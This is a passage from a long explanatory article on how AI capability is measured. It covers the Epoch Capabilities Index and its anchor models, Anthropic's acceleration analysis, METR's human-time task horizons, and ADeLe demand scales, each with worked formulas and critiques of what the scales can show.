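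The best models now score above both anchors, whereas the soft tissues that matter most in CT are close to water. An error in an anchor therefore has a larger effect on the newest models. Suppose better data showed that GPT-5 was more capable than its scores had suggested, so that its true lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 percent wider. GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, but a model at 170, 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would drop to about 166. GPT-4 would move by only half a point.

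### Why Elo ratings need only one reference

Chess ratings use nearly the same curve as the index but need only one reference point. In the Elo system, player A's expected result against player B, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 in the formula fixes the unit. A lead of 400 points always means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 always means an expected result of 64 percent. Adding the same number to every rating leaves these leads unchanged, so the zero has to be set separately, by agreeing on one player's rating.

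The meaning of an index point varies by benchmark, because each benchmark has its own slope. Ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same slope, Epoch AI could set that slope to an agreed number, and one reference model would be enough to fix the scale.

Even Elo's well-defined unit measures only the odds of winning. A chess program that never loses to people has unlimited odds against them, but few would call it infinitely better at chess. This hardly matters in a game, where players mostly care about who wins, but people who use an AI capability score usually care about something other than the benchmark questions.

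### How Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 compare with water and air

Any hospital can obtain water, but outsiders can run Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 only as long as Anthropic and OpenAI offer them, because the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are private.

If a company withdraws an anchor model, the index can continue because the model's old scores stay in the data. But outsiders can't test the model on new benchmarks. Those benchmarks are then linked to the anchor only through other models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks, and each link adds uncertainty.

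Testers also can't retest a withdrawn model when an old test turns out to be faulty. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43 percent in its three easier tiers. Epoch AI uses a model's score on the corrected version if there is one and otherwise rescales the old score. A withdrawn model would have to keep its rescaled score.

Keeping the anchor models available would solve only part of the problem, because they are becoming too weak for new benchmarks. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have an expected score of 1.8 percent. A score that close to zero is a poor measure of how far the model's capability is below the benchmark's difficulty. Evaluators would still need stronger models to link such benchmarks to the scale.

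It is also not entirely clear which reasoning effort setting "GPT-5" refers to. The paper's table lists the model at high effort, while Epoch AI said at the launch of the index that 150 stood for GPT-5 at medium effort. By December 2025, Epoch AI's table listed "GPT-5 (high)" at 150. The current method takes the best score on each benchmark across all effort settings. The choice of setting probably has a small effect. For GPT-5 mini, Epoch AI lists 141.96 at medium effort, and the December table lists 144.19 at high effort, though some of that difference may come from changes in the data between the two tables.

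The values of other models also move. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index fits all the data together, so a model's value can change when results for other models arrive. So far the changes seem small. Between the December 2025 table and a later one, o1 rose from 142.3 to 142.7 and o3 from 146.8 to 147.1. In CT, by contrast, scanning a new material does not change the Hounsfield value of muscle.

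Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive. Within a single fit, changing them would be harmless, because multiplying every old score by one constant and adding another would give the new scores. But a score quoted without its date could become ambiguous.

### Anthropic's search for acceleration

Anthropic has built its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the company's data with the public data, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. They would not be comparable even if both versions used the same two anchors, because every other model's position would still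 depend on the choice of benchmarks.

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. It plotted the scores of its best models against time, fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean progress had become twice as fast. The anchors cannot affect this ratio, because shifting the scale doesn't change either slope and stretching it multiplies both by the same number.

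The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview Anthropic used as the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With it at Claude Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are almost identical, so nearly all the difference in the ratio comes from the later slope, which for Opus 4.6 depends on just two models released two months apart.

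Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The company concluded that its progress had sped up, but that AI had not doubled its pace. Its main evidence was interviews with staff, who credited the gains to human research. Outsiders can't check this easily because Anthropic kept the details of the research confidential. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 1.0 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. That weakens the case for a lasting change, though Opus 4.7 was not meant to be the company's most capable model.

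Ho and colleagues looked for a similar change in the public data. They found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the rate of progress at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They also tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, where it produced false positives 38 percent of the time on average. They therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further study.

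### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Comparing slopes makes sense only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI considers the index linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It cautions that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

Critics object that these gaps are equal because of the link function rather than the data. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 50 to 73 percent, from 73 to 88 percent, and from 88 to 95 percent each count as a gain of one unit on the logistic curve. On a straight line, they would count as gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so the first would be more than three times as large as the last.

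The scores do not show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 percent, and it explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 percent for the logistic curve. Chess organizations switched from their original bell-shaped curve to the logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell-shaped curve predicted. Choosing a curve from results is harder for AI benchmarks, which have far fewer of them, and scores near 0 and 100 percent, where the curves differ most, are noisy. Fixing two anchors doesn't determine the curve either, just as the two fixed points of the Brier Index did not determine its shape.

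The choice of curve seems to matter little for the overall picture, since models' ranks correlate at about 0.97 with their index values. It matters more for finer comparisons, such as whether one release was a larger advance than the next.

The assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve is harder to defend. The index allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and slope, which are again a shift and a stretch. But a benchmark might contain many easy tasks and a few that require a rare skill, so that scores rise quickly, stall, and then rise again as models improve. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. CT has a similar problem with bone, whose Hounsfield value changes with the X-ray energy even though the values of water and air are fixed.

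Ho and colleagues give one example in which the distances conflict with people's impressions. When they included older data, capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many users had found the step to GPT-4 more impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later change less noticeable, and that their estimates for early models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but a critic could equally say that the index was never linear in impressiveness.

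Defenders of the index point out that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in very different subjects. The index also agrees closely with a separate measure based on human working time. This is good evidence that the index puts models in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that the distances between them are right. Another reply is that the exact curve hardly matters as long as every measure keeps improving. That may be true for someone who only wants to know whether AI is getting better, but whether progress is accelerating depends on the shape of the curve.

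### How new benchmarks can tilt the scale

The index treats capability as one quantity, but models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

The mix of benchmarks therefore affects a model's score. Suppose one model has a skill of 3 in coding and 1 in images, and another has 2 in both. If half the benchmarks test each skill, both models get roughly 2. If three-quarters of the benchmarks test coding, the coding specialist gets about 2.5 and the other model stays at 2, even though neither model has changed.

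The mix of benchmarks in the index keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks had just joined. People usually design benchmarks to separate the best current models, so new ones tend to test whatever those models are starting to do well. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. Some of the 2024 acceleration that Ho and colleagues found could come from this change in the tests.

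The slopes fit this explanation. In a reanalysis of Epoch AI's data, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onward averaged about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. But the pattern could have other causes. Most of the tested models are recent and score close to 100 percent on old benchmarks, which makes it hard to estimate how steep the old curves were. The index could also have measured the newer, steeper benchmarks correctly. The data so far can't show which explanation is right.

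Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by randomly dropping some of them 100 times. The estimated rate of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55. This shows that no small group of benchmarks dominates the trend. The test can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because random subsets would have it too.

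They also acknowledge a problem with how the method weighs benchmarks. It uses one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a model with a general index of 160 would be expected to. The separate indexes show where a model is specialized, but the general index still has to combine different skills into one number.

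### A refit with four skills and human test-takers

Adding people to the index shows the problem with a single scale. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and hardly better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single capability number cannot rank people above those models on one benchmark and below them on the other.

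In 2026, researchers refitted the data with four skills for each test-taker. They included nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Their formula is

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

The four θ values are the test-taker's skills, and the λ values show how much each skill counts on the benchmark. The difficulty is d, and g is the score from random guessing. The researchers looked at which benchmarks depended most on each skill and named the skills fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question answering.

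More skills leave more of the scale undetermined. With one skill, the scale can still be shifted and stretched, and two reference models are enough to fix both. With four, one can also blend the skills into each other and change the weights to compensate. In general, this leaves 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 numbers undetermined, and fixing them would take five reference models, each with agreed values for all four skills. Requiring the weights to be positive, as the refit did, rules out only some of the blends.

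The data were also very sparse. Only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Different runs of the fit produced different sets of skills, so the researchers added the assumption that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. They also assumed that a new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the previous one.

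With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four skills but split into two groups on where they placed people. In the larger group, of six runs, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist in agentic capabilities around August 2026, and the trend would take them past a committee of experts by mid-2027. The other four runs placed people much lower on that skill, so models would soon be ahead of every human level. In fluid intelligence, the best models were above the average person in the larger group and below in the smaller one. The two solutions fit the scores equally well.

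The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-skill version, so a single number discards useful information. The evidence behind its comparisons between people and AI is much weaker. Models were ahead of every human level in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but the benchmarks for this skill reward broad recall and don't show whether a model can do research. In legacy question answering, people were ahead, but nobody had tested the latest models on the old benchmarks that define this skill.

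### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's index value without making the model more capable in general, by training it for particular benchmarks or publishing only its best results. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems. To limit selective reporting, it runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. Training for the benchmarks still raises scores, no matter who runs the test. Epoch AI adds that developers of open-weight models may do this more aggressively, in which case their models are further behind private ones than the index suggests.

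Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They counted a benchmark as a likely target if any of eight leading developers had published a result on it. They then took the benchmarks released since 2024 with the most data, nine likely targets and ten others, and estimated each model's capability separately on each set.

Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units, or about 3 index points, higher on the benchmarks developers had likely targeted. That equals two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced differences this large fairly often, with an average p-value of 0.22. This is evidence against a very large effect, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest one. Developers could also have trained for benchmarks they never published results on, which would hide some of the difference.

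Training an anchor model for benchmarks would also distort other models' scores. Suppose GPT-5's capability was 0.12 units lower than its scores suggest, and the other models' scores were accurate. The gap between the anchors would be 0.72 units instead of 0.84, but it would still count as 20 points. Correcting GPT-5's scores would therefore move a model at 170 to about 177, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. Without the correction, every model stronger than GPT-5 would look less capable than it is.

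## METR's time horizon: AI measured in human working time

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expresses AI capability in hours and minutes, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index uses points that mean little outside the index. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

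*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Over that period, the best models' horizons doubled roughly every seven months. These figures are based on how long the tasks take people, not how long they take the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

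### From task results to a horizon

The tasks range from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to making a trading simulator run 30 times faster on a graphics chip, which takes eight hours. Software scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

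Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, α is a slope, and σ is the same logistic function that the Epoch index uses. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50 percent.

The formula is similar to the index's, but a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, which METR knows before it tests any model. Kwa and colleagues can therefore fit each model separately, and a new model's results don't change the horizons of older ones.

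For example, take a model that passes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The log-odds of these results are 1.386 and −1.386. With logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of time counts as 1, the two equations are

1.386 = α × (log h − log 30)

−1.386 = α × (log h − log 480)

Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so subtracting gives α = 2.772 / 4, or 0.69. The horizon lies halfway between the two times on the logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes.

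This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A 50 percent chance is also an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

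### What happens when every human time doubles

If METR had hired people who took exactly twice as long on every task, the half-hour tasks would become one-hour tasks and the eight-hour tasks would become 16-hour tasks. The model would still pass 80 percent of the shorter tasks and 20 percent of the longer ones, so its horizon would double to √(60 × 960) = 240 minutes with no change in the AI results. The doubled horizon fits the same results because log 2h − log 2t equals log h − log t.

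Time has advantages as a unit. A minute is the same everywhere, and time has a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one, whereas an index score of 160 does not represent twice as much as a score of 80. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different kinds of task. But the speed of the people METR timed is not standardized, so another laboratory could hire faster people for the same tasks and publish shorter horizons for the same models.

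Errors in the human times affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, a rise from two hours to four is measured as a rise from four to eight, which is still one doubling. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

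### The people METR timed

METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for beating other testers' times.

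METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times testers took to complete it. If one tester needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, METR records one hour. Failed attempts don't count, and only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Some testers gave up early because they could earn more by moving on to another task. If slower people fail more often, the recorded times are too short, and so are the horizons. ErnestScribbler estimated that taking failures into account would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

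Kwa and colleagues also calculated the testers' own time horizon, the same way they calculate it for AI. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low, but it is still a reason not to assume that an AI with an eight-hour horizon is as good as a person with a working day.

The human times behind the scale come from several sources. METR's employees did the 66 tasks that take less than a minute, using a web page that timed them precisely. Contractors did most of the longer ones. METR counted a few research projects as eight hours because that was the time limit, and used its researchers' estimates for 21 other tasks.

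Familiarity with a project can matter more than general skill. Kwa and colleagues took a few real problems from METR's own software and compared the engineers who maintained it with hired testers. The engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Lewis (2026) rounds this to about ten times in *General capability*. One problem took an engineer five minutes and a tester 81. The testers often had to learn tools that the engineers used every day. A horizon of two hours in testers' time would be about 7 to 24 minutes in the engineers' time.

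The AI models' results on these problems fit the testers' times better than the engineers'. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by an experienced employee. With only four problems, the size of the gap between the testers' and engineers' times is uncertain, but it is too large to ignore.

### Timing errors that change the trend

An error that affects short and long tasks differently can also change the doubling time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four repairs labeled under 15 minutes. The repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs labeled one to four hours took between two and three hours.

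The estimates therefore seem to be too low for easy repairs and about right for hard ones. When they are used as the human times, Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, and the stronger model o1 has a horizon of 51 minutes, compared with 39. Because only the weaker model's horizon shrank, progress looked faster, with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024.

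METR's timings could contain a similar error. If METR assigned its best testers to its hardest tasks, its time estimates for the long tasks would be too low. In the worked example, raising the eight-hour tasks to 16 hours and leaving the half-hour tasks unchanged would raise the horizon from 120 to 170 minutes, and the horizons of stronger models would rise more. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data.

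### The January 2026 revision

METR changed its task set in January 2026, which provides a natural experiment in how much horizons depend on the tasks. The revision, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the new set has 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, five research-engineering projects and the 66 very short tasks.

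| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times that of the original GPT-4 to 61 times, although the models were the same. If the human times had all been wrong by the same factor, correcting them would not have changed that ratio. A simple stretch of the logarithmic scale doesn't explain the changes either, because it would have moved Claude Opus 4.5 further than GPT-5.

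The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, so progress looked faster on the new tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the earliest models and used their old horizons for that calculation.

METR also switched testing software, so the new tasks may not explain all of the change in horizons. To check this, it ran three models on the new tasks with both systems. The horizon for o3 was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, which suggests the software had little effect. Chance may have contributed more, because most of the new horizons are within the old confidence intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Choosing tasks by a fixed rule would make later revisions easier to compare.

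### Running out of long tasks

The horizon is the task length at which a model's success curve crosses 50 percent. When a model passes most of even the longest tasks, that length depends on a few failures or exceeds the length of every task in the set. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new set, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

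These intervals don't show all the uncertainty, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

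*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which tests public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It also reports that horizons had been doubling every four months. At that rate they grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they double every seven months. Horizons from before and after the update may not be directly comparable because the tasks have changed again.

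The update's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One likely reason is that much important work has no clear pass mark. Newsroom America describes two of the new tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results are hard to put on a scale that needs a pass or a fail for every attempt.

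### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Human time can anchor the scale only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and allowed the relationship between that difficulty and human time to be curved, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

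The line was nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. In that range, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small change in results can also change a horizon a lot in the flat range, which may be why the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions changed so much in January.

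The timings may be part of the cause, because they include time spent on things that don't make a task harder. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. Once shifted and rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of the horizons from METR's straight-line method. They were closer to METR's values than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's figures may therefore be better as general ability scores than as literal task lengths.

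Human time can be a much weaker predictor of AI success outside software, and it was a poor one on the video-understanding tasks METR tried. Time is not commutable in such cases, because people are slowed down by different things from those that make the model fail. Even within software, some features make tasks harder for AI than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points at a given length. The average task had 3.2 of them, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

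METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs with eight-hour days. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The growth trend may apply to other work better than the horizon length does, since success rates rose about as quickly on METR's messier tasks as on its cleaner ones.

### Exponential horizons from steady gains

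A doubling every few months sounds like exponential growth in capability. Lewis argues that it may instead come from how people's working times behave. His suggestion is that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. In base 2, this is

t = 2^(d − a)

where d is the task's difficulty and a is the person's ability. One more unit of difficulty doubles the time, and one more unit of ability halves it. If the testers' ability is set at zero, a task's difficulty is just log t, and a model with horizon h has a capability of log h. Models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours then have capabilities that rise in equal steps. The horizon grows exponentially while capability grows in a straight line.

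Decent evidence supports the assumption about people. Psychologists have found that completion times vary roughly lognormally and that abler people are faster by a constant factor. METR's testers showed a similar spread. Lewis also found that the share of METR's tasks that models pass has risen along fairly straight lines, and that each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

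Taking minutes as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came two and a half months later. The 426-minute gain from this single update would then be a bigger advance than all progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

One reply is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis thinks horizons are too loosely linked to economic value to support this, and notes that programmers' measured productivity has not risen to match longer horizons. He also accepts that the data fit either reading, much as the data in the Epoch index fit more than one link function. The doubling time is still useful for describing which tasks models can finish, but it can't show that capability itself is doubling.

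### How passing more tasks can lower a horizon

Lewis reports the stranger result that crediting Claude Opus 4.6 with every short task it failed lowers the model's time horizon by about 25 percent.

This happens because of the curve's slope. If a model passes 98 percent of one-minute tasks and 60 percent of eight-hour tasks, the curve through these two points reaches 50 percent at 16.4 hours. If the model instead passes 99.5 percent of the one-minute tasks, the curve must drop more steeply to reach the same 60 percent at eight hours. It then crosses 50 percent at 13.3 hours, so the better model has a 19 percent shorter horizon.

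This can happen because METR's original method gives each model its own slope and uses the whole curve to place a point near or beyond the longest tasks. If the slope were fixed, extra successes could only raise the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one slope for all models also improved predictions on unseen tasks, according to 11 of their 12 measures, so this correction seems sensible.

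### Converting between horizons and index points

The logarithm of the time horizon agrees fairly well with the Epoch index. Ho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between them, so one accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in the other.

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 give a rough conversion between the index and METR's time horizons. The two models are 25 points apart on the index, and METR's original horizons for them, 5.4 and 138 minutes, are 4.7 doublings apart, so one doubling corresponds to about 5.3 points. By this conversion, o3, at 146.7 points, should have a horizon of 90 minutes, close to METR's original 94. Claude Opus 4, at 140.7 points, should have a horizon of 41 minutes, less than half of METR's original 86. The conversion is therefore good enough for a broad comparison but not for ranking similar models.

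The number of points per doubling also depends on METR's tasks. With the January 2026 horizons, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 5.9 doublings apart, and one doubling corresponds to only 4.2 points.

Both scales show faster progress from about 2024, but Lewis doubts that they confirm each other. Around that time, the Epoch index added many benchmarks suited to the new reasoning models. By then, the best models had also passed nearly all of METR's very short tasks, so further gains on its scale came from the longer HCAST tasks. If those tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like an acceleration on METR's scale too. When Kwa and colleagues left out the very short tasks and looked only at models from 2023 onward, they found a doubling time of 172 days instead of 207, a difference within the margin of error.

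## Capability levels defined by the share of humanity that succeeds

METR's time horizon depends on which skilled workers METR timed. Another proposal uses all of humanity as the reference, so a task's level reflects the share of living people who could do it. It builds on ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of scales that a language model uses to rate a task's demands.

### Rating tasks on 18 scales

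*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) divides the demands of a task into 18 kinds. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, and two are how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Each kind has a written rubric that describes levels 0 to 5, with three example tasks per level. Level 5 also covers everything harder, so the researchers write it as 5+.

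The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers checked 900 of its ratings. On an agreement index where 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the researchers' consensus. The researchers averaged 0.83 with one another before discussing their differences. People who had not worked on the project might agree less.

The choice of rater seems to matter little as long as the rater is a strong model. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for a much smaller Llama model.

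### From successes to a level

To find a model's level in natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than natural science. They plot the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level, fit a logistic curve, and take the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Llama-3.1-405B has a level of 4.3 by this method. It answered 62 percent of the natural science questions correctly. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower that figure to below 40 percent, but the level would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would not change. Other models' results don't affect the level either, though they can change a model's value on the Epoch index.

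The curve rests on one strong assumption. The researchers add an artificial data point with no successes at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. Few questions are hard enough to show where the best models start to fail, so this point probably has a large influence on levels above 5.

A model's 18 levels form a profile that can be compared with the demands of a new task. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its level on the second ability is too low.

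For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using each question's 18 ratings and how hard its answer is to guess. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. The average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's ranking score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, not an accuracy. Its ranking score on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85.

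The profile alone predicts less well. A simple formula based on guessability and the gaps between a model's levels and a question's demands scored 0.76 in the *Nature* supplement, even though it was tested on the same questions used to set the levels. The 18 ratings are still much more informative than a single one. On familiar tasks, a trained predictor scored 0.84 with all 18 ratings and 0.73 with only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

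### Levels as shares of the world population

Zhou and colleagues wanted level 3 in one ability to be as demanding as level 3 in another. They used a rule of thumb, based partly on education statistics, that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can do a task at level l. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero and colleagues, replaces the rule with a formula:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of all people who would succeed, and B is the base of the logarithm. B sets the unit of the scale, because each extra level divides p by B. If 2 percent of people would succeed, the level is 1.7 with base 10 and 2.8 with base 4.

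The formula sets zero at tasks that everyone can do, so Romero and colleagues treat the result as a ratio scale. Doubling a level squares the share of people who succeed, whatever the base. A task that 0.04 percent of people can do has a level of 3.4 with base 10 and 5.6 with base 4, both twice the level of a task that 2 percent can do. No real task has a level of exactly zero, because the world population includes babies.

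The zero point also varies between definitions. For part of their analysis, Romero and colleagues use log_B(√B / p), which adds half a level to every task. The original rule of thumb adds a whole level. With base 10, the 2 percent task is therefore at level 1.7, 2.2 or 2.7, depending on the definition.

### From the people tested to all humanity

Romero and colleagues collected results from five tests and kept only questions that need no pictures.

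| Test | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, a school test | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, a school test | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, reasoning puzzles | Mainly students, about 75% of the original sample in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British adults, mostly in middle age or older | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, questions for comparing people with AI | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

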